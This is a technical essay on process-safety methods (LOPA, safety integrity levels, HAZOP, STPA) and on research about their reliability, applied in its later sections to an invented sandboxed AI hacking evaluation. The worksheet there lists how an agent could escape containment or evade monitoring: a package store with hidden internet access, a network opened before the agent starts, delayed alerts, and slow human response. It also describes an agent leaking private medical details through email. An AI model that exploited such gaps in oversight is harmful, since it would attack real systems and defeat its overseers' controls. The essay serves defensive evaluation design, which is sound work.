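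A warning helps people escape only if someone has detected the overflow and people hear the warning, know where to go and get there before the vapour ignites. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore treats warning and evacuation as, at most, part of a layer that also includes detection. Such a layer may be good enough when the team estimates the risk to one particular worker. It is only partly effective for everyone in the area, because some people will probably not get out, so the group accounts for evacuation in the estimated number of casualties instead of as a protection layer.

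A general instruction to "monitor tank levels carefully" earns no credit because it does not say who should look or when, so nobody can test whether it works. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives no credit for occasional checks. But a check can earn credit if a written procedure sets the times, the operator has time for it, someone verifies that it happens, and the person checking can stop the flow. AIChE includes standard operating procedures among the possible layers of protection. A procedure should be judged by whether it leads a particular person to notice the specific problem and stop it.

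Training, warnings and procedures can still be useful, so a team should keep them in the plant even if it leaves them out of the multiplication.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers call the tank's automatic shut-off a safety instrumented function. Its sensor, logic unit and valve together bring the process to a safe state. International standards sort these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by PFD.

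| Level | PFD | Factor by which it reduces the accident's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The shut-off's PFD of 0.01 is the figure Purdue University's course uses for any SIL 2 function, and the worst performance that level allows. To close the tenfold gap by improving the shut-off alone, the site would need a PFD of 0.001, which the course credits to SIL 3. Higher levels usually require duplicate equipment. In the course's examples, a typical SIL 1 design adds one sensor and one valve to the ordinary controls, while a SIL 2 design adds two of each, and either sensor can trigger the shutdown.

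Analysts cannot assign a PFD below 0.1 to a control system that does not meet the standard for safety systems, even if its owner believes it is more reliable. The same limit applies to an alarm that works through that system.

A PFD is also meaningful only for a safeguard that the plant needs occasionally. The University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a lecture on the general standard for such systems, notes that some methods of setting a SIL suit only this low-demand use. The usual dividing line is one demand a year. For a function that works more often or continuously, the standard uses the hourly rate of dangerous failures instead.

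### Conditional modifiers

The solvent calculation assumed that every overflow kills someone. Suppose the team now estimates that the vapour would ignite half the time, and that someone would be within range a fifth of the time. The expected frequency of a death falls to 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.00001 a year, so the site exactly meets the target without buying any equipment.

This may be a fair description of the risk, since many overflows would hurt nobody. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that leaving such factors out can overestimate the risk, but they recommend against using conditional modifiers in most cases, because a site cannot test them as it tests a valve and rarely notices when they change. If the company later puts an office next to the tank, someone is more likely to be within range, but nobody may think to revise the LOPA. Bridges and colleagues also report that some analysts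 have used conditional modifiers to force a result to meet its target. They would rather use a less strict target, such as 0.001 a year for a single death, and count only features that a site can prove in the field.

These probabilities also have to be independent of the accident. An operator may normally spend little time near the tank, but one who responds to an alarm by going to look is likely to be there when the vapour ignites. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives this example and adds that emergency vehicles could ignite the vapour.

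Another probability, that of an enabling condition, applies before anything has gone wrong. An enabling condition must be present for the initiating event to lead to an accident, and the most common one is the fraction of the year when the plant is at risk. If a site fills a tank 50 times a year for 24 hours each time, it is filling for 1,200 of 8,760 hours, or 13.7 per cent of the year. A gauge failure in the remaining hours may be harmless, but only if someone would discover it before the next filling. Otherwise, a gauge that sticks while the tank is idle can cause an overflow days later.

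### Several ways to start the same accident

A HAZOP often lists several causes of the same overflow, perhaps in different rows. Each cause gets its own calculation, and the total frequency of the accident is the sum:

F = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, by Chambers (2020) of HSE, shows what can happen if a team skips this step. It uses the invented example of a tank that receives petrol from ships. The tank has an alarm, a regular level check by a second operator and an automatic trip, each with a PFD of 0.1 when it works independently of the initiating event. A large explosion requires both calm weather and delayed ignition, which have conditional modifiers of 0.03 and 0.8 respectively.

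| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Alarm's PFD | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1, at risk 13.7% of the time | 1 | 3.3 |
| An operator selects the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| An operator miscalculates the free space | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| The ship delivers too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| The tank's inlet valve sticks open | 0.02, at risk 13.7% of the time | 1 | 0.7 |
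| All five | | | 22 |

The three human errors have no time-at-risk factor because they can happen only during a filling. Chambers assumes one error in 200 fillings, which comes to 0.25 errors a year at 50 fillings a year.

The target is 0.1 explosions per million years, because an explosion on this scale could kill people outside the site. A team that looked only at the worst initiating event would conclude it needed a new safety function with a PFD of about 0.017, which is SIL 1. Adding up all five events lowers the required PFD to about 0.0046, which is SIL 2, so a team that considered only the worst one would buy equipment that isn't reliable enough.

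Even this careful example seems to contain a shared component. The calculation credits the second operator and the automatic trip as separate layers, but the operator stops the filling by triggering that trip, so a trip valve that failed to close would defeat both. Under the strict rule the team could count only one of them, which would bring the total to 220 explosions per million years and require the new function to meet SIL 3.

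The sum also depends on the team knowing all the initiating events. Chambers advises gathering every HAZOP row that leads to the same accident, then using a demand tree to search for more causes. The team writes the accident at the top of a page and keeps asking how it could happen, until it reaches events it can assign a frequency to. The Process Safety Leadership Group tells teams to leave all safeguards out of the tree, partly because this helps them think of causes that no existing safeguard covers.

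## How well the methods have worked in the process industries

A HAZOP can miss a hazard, and a LOPA can put the wrong frequency on a hazard that the HAZOP found. By 1985, before LOPA existed, critics were complaining that safety analyses overlooked causes of accidents and estimated risks inaccurately. Suokas's *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish dissertation from that year, called empirical evaluations of these limitations "quite uncommon". There are still only a few, and most are small.

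### How many hazards a review finds

To test HAZOP, Suokas checked whether analysts studying the same system separately found the same things, then compared HAZOP's findings with those of other methods and with accident records.

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome report that HAZOP found 89 per cent of the hazards within its scope that occurred in the experiments, and 71 per cent of those in accident reports. The separate analysts did less well. They all found the full set of hazards in only one of three studies, and the share found fell as low as 50 per cent for the events and underlying conditions that could lead to an accident. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas thought the search procedure was partly responsible, because guide words indicate where to look but do not take a team through every possibility.

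In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from an accident databank. For each factor that had contributed to an incident, they judged whether a plant-wide analysis would have identified it. They considered four methods: HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (a search for mistakes in each step of an operator's task) and the management oversight and risk tree (a chart of ways that management can fail).

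| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment and process | 0.66 |
| Human actions | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All factors | 0.55 |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnoses of what the process was doing. The researchers expected the methods to reveal management and information problems more often in general terms than as specific failures.

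These figures cover all four methods together, so they do not show how HAZOP would have done alone. The researchers were also judging what the analyses would have found if someone had carried them out, and knowing how each incident had happened could have made some factors seem easier to find than they were. A team does not always need to find every factor, though, because removing one is sometimes enough to prevent the accident.

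*Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models* (Taylor, 2025) describes risk analyses that Taylor carried out for 105 process plants over 36 years. Taylor led HAZOP workshops with the plants' engineers and senior operators, and separately studied human error and equipment condition. Follow-up studies at the end of the period found 82 major accidents, which had killed 168 people. The analyses had predicted half of the accidents, but poor safety management meant that nobody prevented them. The other half involved rare types of hazard that the analysts had not known about.

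Taylor's study is a self-assessment, and it does not show how many accidents the analyses prevented. But it is the closest thing to a long-term test of HAZOP, and it distinguishes two problems that have different remedies.

A better HAZOP would not have done much to prevent a refinery fire in 2022. According to AIHA (2024), an American association for occupational health specialists, the refinery's hazard analyses had already identified the risk of overflows, but the refinery had no safeguard to stop liquid naphtha from overflowing out of a tower into a line meant for vapour.

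Taylor proposes checking each analysis against a large database of past accidents to find hazards that the analysts do not know about. The chemical industry has many decades of case histories for this purpose, far more than AI laboratories have.

### What a second team adds

If two teams review the same system independently, the hazards that only one of them finds show how much a single review can miss. Caseley and colleagues had an unusual chance to make this comparison when two companies were competing to supply Britain's Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both companies worked from the same requirements and safety standard and used HAZOP along with checklists and past experience. They recorded 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work.

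Midway through the competition, an independent auditor compared the two lists of hazards. One company had 45 and the other had 33, but only 22 appeared on both. For example, one company had not listed excessive vibration, and the other had not listed inadequate ventilation. At the end, a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, found that 35 of 46 hazards appeared on both lists.

Caseley and colleagues then estimated how many hazards both companies had missed, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later checks what fraction of a new catch has marks. If the two catches contain N₁ and N₂ animals, and N₁₂ animals are in both, the estimated population is:

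N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

For the midway lists, this gives 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards. The companies had found 56 between them, so about 11 were probably on neither list. For the final lists, the estimate is 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, which leaves only about one hazard on neither list.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. An analyst using LOPA makes the same mistake by treating two alarms on one sensor as independent.

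The companies agreed less about how severe the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, but for two others, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some of the disagreement came from real differences between the designs, such as one company's use of more toxic materials.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, reports closer agreement between teams in its own trials. At several sites, two equally expert teams reviewed the same process unit. Their findings overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. The consultancy does not give the number of scenarios or explain how it matched them.

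Suppose each team had listed 100 major scenarios, and 95 were on both lists. The two teams together would have missed less than one scenario by the biologists' formula. This estimate is probably too low, because teams that use the same method and drawings are likely to miss some of the same scenarios. A second team is a good check for things the first team forgot, but it may not know about the rare hazards that accounted for half the accidents in Taylor's study.

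### What accident files leave out

Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, analysed 68 completed investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates accidental chemical releases. Wherever a company had performed a PHA, Baybutt found deficiencies in it. Teams had failed to identify the accident scenario, or had relied on procedures and on safeguards described too generally. The average accident involved five safety issues, and one involved 13. Baybutt saw no sign that these issues were becoming less common.

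Accident investigations would probably find flaws in PHAs even if PHAs worked well, because nobody investigates the accidents they prevent, such as an explosion averted by a shut-off valve that a PHA team added. Suppose that PHAs prevented 95 out of every 100 accidents that would otherwise have happened. The CSB would see only the other five, and its investigators could probably find something wrong with the PHA in each of them.

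Only 28 of the 68 accidents happened in processes covered by OSHA's safety rule. The rule did not require a PHA for the processes involved in the other 40. The 68 cases are therefore better evidence of how PHAs fail than of how often they fail.

In *From Reports to Insights*, Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026) classified 81 releases that American companies had reported between 2020 and 2025, and never found PHA to be the primary cause. This seems to contradict Baybutt's conclusion. The most common primary causes were poorly maintained equipment (22 cases) and human and organisational factors (19). But the researchers defined the primary cause as the one that led directly to the release. If a corroded pipe bursts, the primary cause is the corrosion, even if a HAZOP team should have noticed the risk years before. Their finding therefore does not show that the PHAs were good, just as Baybutt's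 does not show that PHA is ineffective.

Hindsight also affects these studies. A chain of events looks obvious once it has happened, so investigators may conclude that any competent team would have predicted it. The US National Academies suggest a fairer test: checking the safety analyses of similar plants. If the teams that wrote those analyses also failed to anticipate the chain, investigators should be wary of blaming the team whose plant had the accident.

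The most useful evidence would be a comparison of accident rates at plants with better and worse PHAs, but nobody appears to have published one. In *An investigative study on the effective utilization of process hazard analysis*, Poojary, Dawson and Sachidananda (2024) surveyed 36 people, who generally viewed PHA favourably, but their opinions are a poor substitute for accident rates. Even a proper comparison would be hard to interpret, because a company that takes its HAZOPs seriously probably also maintains its pumps and trains its operators, and any of these could explain a lower accident rate.

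### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

Non-routine operations, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance, were the most common problem in Baybutt's cases. They were an issue in 62 per cent of all the accidents and 64 per cent of those covered by OSHA's rule.

An explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two workers, and 167 other people reported injuries. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reports that a reboiler, a vessel for heating liquid, was out of service and isolated from its pressure relief device but still contained a liquid propane mixture. During non-routine work, heat entered the reboiler, and the pressure rose until the shell burst. The CSB found weaknesses in the plant's PHAs, procedures, management of change and reviews before start-up.

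A HAZOP that examined the reboiler only in normal service would probably have credited the relief device as a safeguard. The drawing still showed the device, but the device could not protect the reboiler after someone had closed off the connection between them. To find this scenario, the team would have had to study the steps for taking the reboiler out of service and bringing it back.

According to the Process Improvement Institute, 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during non-routine operations, yet more than 80 per cent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not cover these operations properly. The consultancy sells HAZOPs and gives no data for these figures, but Baybutt's results are broadly consistent with them.

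In the recent data, 50 of the 81 releases that Al-Douri and colleagues classified (62 per cent) happened either outside normal operation or during maintenance on running equipment. They counted maintenance on running equipment as normal operation, so their own total for normal operation is 41, including ten releases that involved such work. Of the other 40, 25 happened while the process was shut down for maintenance. The match between the 62 per cent and Baybutt's figure is partly a coincidence, since the definitions differ and these classifications rest on short summaries of cases that the CSB did not fully investigate.

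If a plant spent 5 per cent of its time outside normal operation and had only half its accidents then, the hourly risk in those periods would still be 19 times as high as in normal operation.

A large part of the work of running AI evaluations is building an environment, changing it between runs and taking it down. A review that covered only the time when the agent was running would miss these steps, and missing the equivalent steps is the most common omission in the chemical industry's reviews.

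### Whether the method or its users are at fault

Some researchers think that HAZOP itself is inadequate. Leveson, who developed the main alternative, STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that HAZOP and other old methods rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because computing, the role of people and the scale of production have changed. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (2017), call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that neither HAZOP nor FMEA can guarantee completeness.

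Practitioners tend to blame missed hazards on how companies use the method. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), a conference paper that draws on CSB investigations, attributes undetected hazards to "continued misapplication". The Process Improvement Institute accepts that every team will miss something, but maintains that a HAZOP finds nearly all the major scenarios if the leader is competent, the team is expert, the drawings and procedures are up to date, and the team also studies the non-routine operations. It usually explains a missed scenario by saying that the client would not agree to a study of the non-routine operations. It suggests closing that gap first because it considers the other limitations small in comparison.

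This defence is difficult to test because it involves so many conditions that anyone can explain a missed hazard by pointing to one the team failed to meet. Taylor's results also suggest that expertise has limits, because half of the accidents involved hazards that experienced analysts had not known about. But evidence that HAZOP misses hazards does not show that STPA would find them.

Some of the omissions come from habits that a team could change. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) describes ten common mistakes. One is to dismiss any scenario that requires two independent failures as "double jeopardy", which teams consider too unlikely to discuss, although major accidents have usually involved several failures. Another is to describe a consequence only as "potential overpressurization", without saying how severe it would be. A vessel at 1.3 times its rated pressure may only deform, but one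 at 3.5 times will almost certainly burst.

For the most severe outcomes, Miller and Lakhani advise teams to assume the accident happens and ask how anyone would detect it and limit the damage. In their example, a team that can't think of what would make a compressor vibrate until it leaks can still recommend vibration sensors and gas detectors. This approach could be useful in AI tests, where a team may have no idea how an agent would get out of its sandbox.

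### Fifteen calculations for similar tanks

LOPA's numbers have had less scrutiny than HAZOP's lists of hazards. The most revealing study came after the Buncefield explosion, when British fuel companies submitted LOPAs of tank overfills to the regulator, HSE. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these for HSE, seven of them in detail.

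All 15 analyses concerned the risk of overfilling tanks of flammable liquid, typically petrol. When the reviewers added up the frequencies of the initiating events in each analysis, the totals ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year. One company expected something to start going wrong about once in 4,300 years, and another about once a month. The highest total was 50,000 times the lowest, and with those two analyses excluded, the highest was still 760 times the lowest. A tenfold error is enough to change the safety integrity level that a shut-off system needs.

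Some of this variation may be legitimate. The sites did not all store the same liquid, and they received it by ship, pipeline or railcar. Filling a tank every day creates more chances for error than filling it monthly. Some analysts may also have included an operator's checks in the initiating frequency, while others counted them as a protection layer. But differences between the sites can hardly explain a frequency of once in 300 million years (0.00000000333 a year) for one of the initiating events.

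The reviewers suggest how such numbers arise. Several analysts had split an initiating event into smaller steps, given each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent. Suppose an overfill requires an operator to misjudge the space in the tank, misread the gauge and skip a check. If each mistake happens once in 1,000 fillings, multiplying gives one overfill in a billion fillings. But an operator who is exhausted, or has the wrong tank in mind, may well make all three mistakes during the same filling.

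The analyses had other weaknesses in common:

- Many did not show that their protection layers were independent. The same level sensor or controller often seemed to serve more than one.
- All 15 relied on figures from an international standard without enough justification, although the standard offers them only as suggested ranges.
- None explained how the team had identified its initiating events, so a reader could not tell whether any were missing.
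- Only one tested how far the result would change if an input were different.

In 11 of the 15 cases, the protection was two alarms that each depended on an operator's response. If the same person answers both, a strict analyst would credit only one. Another company multiplied its result by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, which made the risk look ten times smaller. The reviewers advised removing both factors.

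These mistakes could affect decisions. One company submitted only an annotated spreadsheet, which suggested that no further protection was needed. The reviewers thought the company might need a shut-off system of at least SIL 1 once the errors were corrected. The company later decided to install one at SIL 2.

Most of the recommendations were nevertheless sensible. In eleven analyses, the analysts recommended a new or upgraded system with a safety integrity level, typically one that would close the inlet valve automatically. The reviewers approved of this, given the problems they had found. Perhaps the analysts would have recommended these systems without the calculations, so soon after Buncefield. If so, the calculations mainly documented decisions the analysts had already made by judgement.

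Chambers and colleagues took the documents at face value, without visiting the sites, and they acknowledge that some of their criticisms may be wrong because the documents were open to interpretation. HSE chose the 15 analyses, which may not represent LOPAs in general. Later analyses may also be better, since the review was meant to help improve guidance and training.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

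The fuel companies were analysing different tanks, but in ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams analysed the same site (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and HSE. The site was an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and deliveries by ship, lorry and pipeline. All the teams had the same documents, made one visit and shared the answers to their questions.

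The analysts in the exercise used full quantitative risk analysis, which is more detailed than LOPA and includes models of how a gas cloud would spread. But both methods need estimates of how often equipment fails, so the exercise is a reasonable guide to how far competent analysts can disagree about those estimates.

The teams used various combinations of HAZOP, checklists and diagrams that work back from an accident. Their scenarios differed considerably in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

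They disagreed much more about the numbers. One result was the distance from the store at which a permanent resident would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying in an accident there. Among the five teams with comparable results, the average distance ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. A local authority could have allowed or refused the same housing development depending on which team it had hired.

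The organisers then looked for the reasons and found that the teams had made different assumptions about basic facts. For one pipe, the assumed length ranged from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed 20 hours of use a year while another assumed 8,000. The organisers fixed these values and asked the teams to recalculate. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, before and after this change.

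| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe at a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship breaks or disconnects from its unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Lorry breaks or disconnects from its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a lorry's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For seven of the 11 events that all the teams considered, the highest estimate was now at most 100 times the lowest. Agreeing on the facts almost eliminated the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe. It made little difference to the disagreement about the unloading arms, and the estimates for the lorry's tank moved further apart.

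Most of the remaining disagreement about the lorry's unloading arm came from one team. It considered four causes of failure: the arm breaks, the lorry moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the rates for the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, but the other teams' estimates may have been too low, since lorries do sometimes drive off while still connected. The exercise measured how far the teams disagreed, and nobody compared their estimates with actual accident rates.

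The team that considered more causes had to guess more of its inputs. Anyone calculating how often an AI agent might escape from a test is likely to face the same problem, because most causes of an escape will probably resemble the badly connected flange, for which no table of failure rates exists.

Vague language also caused trouble. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that it released all its ammonia at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that only 40 per cent of the roof would break. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the definition of the scenario contributed more to the uncertainty in the final risk than any of the failure frequencies did. An AI laboratory could avoid this problem with little effort by stating exactly what it means by an escape.

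Analysts may also underestimate the uncertainty in their own numbers. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team gave an error range for its estimate. These ranges were much narrower than the spread of estimates between teams.

The teams agreed more closely on which events were more likely than others. Of the six that estimated frequencies, four ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely event. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, all six ranked rupture of a lorry's tank as the least likely. A company with several safeguards to add and a limited budget often needs an order of priority.

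The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require instead of estimating frequencies, so it ranked an accident with three barriers as less likely than one with two. This put the lorry's tank among the most likely events and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the team had not considered how strong each barrier was. Three weak safeguards can easily offer less protection than one good one, so a laboratory that cannot estimate its PFDs could make the same mistake if it counts safeguards instead.

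## A HAZOP of an agentic evaluation, worked through

This example and its figures are invented. A laboratory wants to know how often a new model can break into a small company's network, and an outside partner builds and hosts a capture-the-flag exercise to measure this. The agent's instructions describe a fictional courier company and ask for a flag stored on the company's server, which is really a practice machine. The laboratory has switched off the classifiers that would normally block hacking, and the agent is not meant to have internet access.

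The agent attempts the exercise 2,000 times, in batches of 40 simultaneous runs, with a limit of four hours per run. If every run took the full four hours, the test would last 200 hours, or just over eight days. Repeating the exercise this many times gives a precise success rate, but it also makes rare faults more likely to occur at least once. If the practice machine fails to start in 1% of runs, then in 20 runs the agent will have instructions to attack a machine that isn't there.

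### Five nodes and their design intent

The HAZOP team works from a network diagram, the agent's instructions and the procedure for starting and ending a batch, rather than from a piping diagram. It divides the test into five nodes.

| Node | Design intent |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Every run gives the agent the same approved text, which names one target, describes the flag and states the scope |
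| Agent to practice target | The agent can reach one working practice machine, which no other run uses and which holds a flag that it is possible to retrieve within four hours |
| Agent to shared software service | The agent can download approved software packages from a store that serves all 40 runs, but cannot change anything in the store |
| Environment to outside network | No data passes in either direction from the moment the agent starts until staff have wiped the environment |
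| Logs to monitor to person on duty | A log records every command within a minute; a monitoring program checks the log and reports anything outside the scope; the person on duty pauses the run within 15 minutes |

The intent for the outside network applies only once the agent starts, because the partner's staff need a connection before then to load software. If the team had written only "no internet access", that would have been false during set-up, and the team might never have asked who closes the connection, or when.

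### The worksheet

A full study would produce many more rows than these twelve.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | PART OF the text is missing: nothing states the scope | The laboratory and the partner each expect the other to write it | The agent treats every machine it can reach as a target | The sandbox | Name one person who approves the whole text |
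| Instructions | OTHER THAN the intended target: the fictional company's name belongs to a real one | The partner makes up a name without checking it | The agent attacks the real company if it can reach the internet | The block on outside traffic | Use a web address that nobody else can own |
| Practice target | NO reachable target | The practice machine fails to start | The agent looks for something else to attack, and the run counts as a failure by the model | None | Check the machine before starting the agent, and end the run if the machine stops responding |
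| Practice target | NO valid solution | An update removes the planted weakness | The agent spends four hours on less and less likely approaches, and the score is wrong | The partner solved the exercise once, before the update | Solve it again after every change |
| Practice target | MORE time than planned | The timer runs on the agent's own machine, which stalls | The run continues after the person on duty has gone home | The timer | Add a timer outside the environment that shuts the run down |
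| Practice target | AS WELL AS the flag, the machine holds real passwords | The partner built it from a copy of an office server | The agent obtains access to real accounts | None | Build practice machines from scratch |
| Shared service | AS WELL AS its own run, an agent affects other runs | The store keeps files that agents save there | The results are no longer independent, and damage from one run can spread | A read-only setting that nobody has tested | Give each run its own store and delete it afterwards |
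| Shared service | MORE connections than planned: the store can reach the internet | The store automatically fetches any package it lacks | The environment has an outside connection that the diagram omits | None | Load a fixed list of packages, then disconnect the store |
| Outside network | MORE traffic than none | The laboratory and the partner each believe the other has blocked it | The agent can reach real systems | A clause in the contract | Test the block from inside the environment before each batch |
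| Outside network | BEFORE: the agent starts, and then staff close the set-up connection | Staff are behind schedule | The agent has internet access for several minutes | A written checklist | Make the software refuse to start a batch while the connection is open |
| Logs and alerts | LATE alert | The monitoring program reads each log only when the run ends | The person on duty learns of a problem up to four hours afterwards | None | Check the logs during the run |
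| Logs and alerts | NO response to an alert | The person is used to false alarms, or only the partner can stop the run | The agent continues outside the scope | The four-hour limit | Pause the run automatically if nobody responds within a minute |

Several of these rows resemble incidents that laboratories disclosed in 2026. Anyone who writes such a worksheet now already knows about those incidents, so the example can't show that a team would have thought of these rows before the incidents happened.

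Some rows depend on knowledge that only one person at the meeting is likely to have. For instance, the laboratory's staff may think of the software store as part of the sandbox, while the partner's engineer knows that it fetches missing packages from the internet. The team might find this escape route by asking where the store gets its contents, just as it would ask where a liquid comes from.

The block on outside traffic matters in more rows than the table shows. A real company's name, a missing target, an unsolvable exercise and a set of real passwords probably do little harm to outsiders while the block works, but all four become dangerous at once if it fails. The team should therefore treat the block as a shared dependency, like a sensor that serves both a gauge and an alarm.

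The worst outcome in the worksheet requires several deviations at once: the practice machine fails to start, the agent searches for the courier company by name, the name belongs to a real business, and the internet is reachable. This combination is more likely than it may seem, because every run uses the same instructions. If the name belongs to a real business in one run, it does in all 2,000, and a faulty network setting may also be present in every run. Only the practice machine's failure has to happen by chance, and at one failure in 100 runs it would happen about 20 times.

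The worksheet also protects the results. Suppose the model can solve the exercise unaided in 200 of the 2,000 runs, a success rate of 10 per cent. If one agent leaves the answer in the shared store and 500 agents that would otherwise have failed find it, the measured rate rises to 35 per cent. The laboratory would greatly overestimate the model's ability, even though no one outside was harmed. If the exercise had no solution, the laboratory would underestimate the model's ability instead.

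Giving each run its own store is an inherently safer design, because it removes the route between runs. But staff then have to load 40 stores and close 40 connections before each batch. The team would need to review the outside network again and ask what happens if staff leave one connection open.

The instructions could also tell the agent to stop if it cannot find its target. That would be worth doing, but it relies on the agent to comply, and the laboratory is running the test partly because it does not know how this model behaves. Checking the practice machine with a separate program does not depend on the agent.

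### Where HAZOP fits an agent badly

HAZOP can also be used on systems without pipes. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023) compares it with STPA on driverless port equipment, and notes that engineers had already used HAZOP successfully for new mining and construction machinery. An agent is harder to analyze than a machine, though, because it chooses its own steps.

Liquid in a pipe goes where the pipe leads unless something breaks, but an agent has no fixed flow and can combine connections in ways its designers did not consider. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.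 All three tools work properly, and the harm comes from using one tool's output in another. A HAZOP team could find this by applying the guide word AS WELL AS to the content of the email, but only if it also considered what the agent had read earlier.

An agent's behaviour also has no normal value. "More flow" in the solvent example means more than 20 cubic metres an hour, but "more persistence" has no such reference point, because the test exists to find out how the model behaves. The team can use measurable quantities, such as hours, commands, data downloaded and machines contacted, but these help with only some problems. If earlier models used about 1,500 commands per run, an alarm at 3,000 would catch an agent stuck in a loop but miss a harmful action that takes one command. A more capable model may also need fewer commands for everything.

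Under the guide word OTHER THAN, a team could spend days listing what an agent might do with a practice machine besides retrieving the flag, and the list would still be incomplete. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP suffers from a "combinatorial explosion" when analysts consider too many deviations or too much detail, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. Even this small test has 330 possible cells if each of the five nodes has six properties and the team uses all eleven guide words. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 27 hours.

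The team can limit the work by recording what the agent might gain instead of how it might gain it. In one row, the team could assume that the agent has complete control of the practice machine and ask what it can reach from there. The machine has only a few connections, even though there may be endless ways to misuse it. This approach needs an accurate diagram, and it does not reveal undiscovered flaws in a barrier. To account for those, the team has to assume that the barrier fails and ask what would limit the damage.

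According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only from a deviation from the design intent. The invented test contains a counterexample. Suppose the agent issues a command every ten seconds and begins to attack a machine outside the scope. The alert arrives promptly, and the person on duty pauses the run 14 minutes later. This meets the design intent, which allows 15 minutes, but the agent has issued 84 commands by then. The intended response time was itself unsafe, and the guide word LATE does not apply because nothing was late.

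### The same test under STPA

Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) start from the harm they want to prevent and work out how the people and programs in charge could fail to prevent it. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it covers unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs normally produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted these signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, but nobody had included the false signals in the software's requirements.

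An STPA has four steps.

**The analysts define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. For the invented test, the analysts might list damage to an outside organisation and a misleading result. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the agent can act on systems outside the scope". Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not be able to act on such systems. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards and refining them later.

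One step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The laboratory's test manager approves the instructions. The partner's engineer sets up the network and starts each batch, and the person on duty can pause it. The agent appears twice, because people control it and it controls the practice machine. Leveson and Thomas write that "control is different from obedience", so placing the agent under someone's control in the diagram does not assume that it will comply.

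**Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command in the diagram, the analysts consider four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Someone gives it when it causes a hazard.
- Someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

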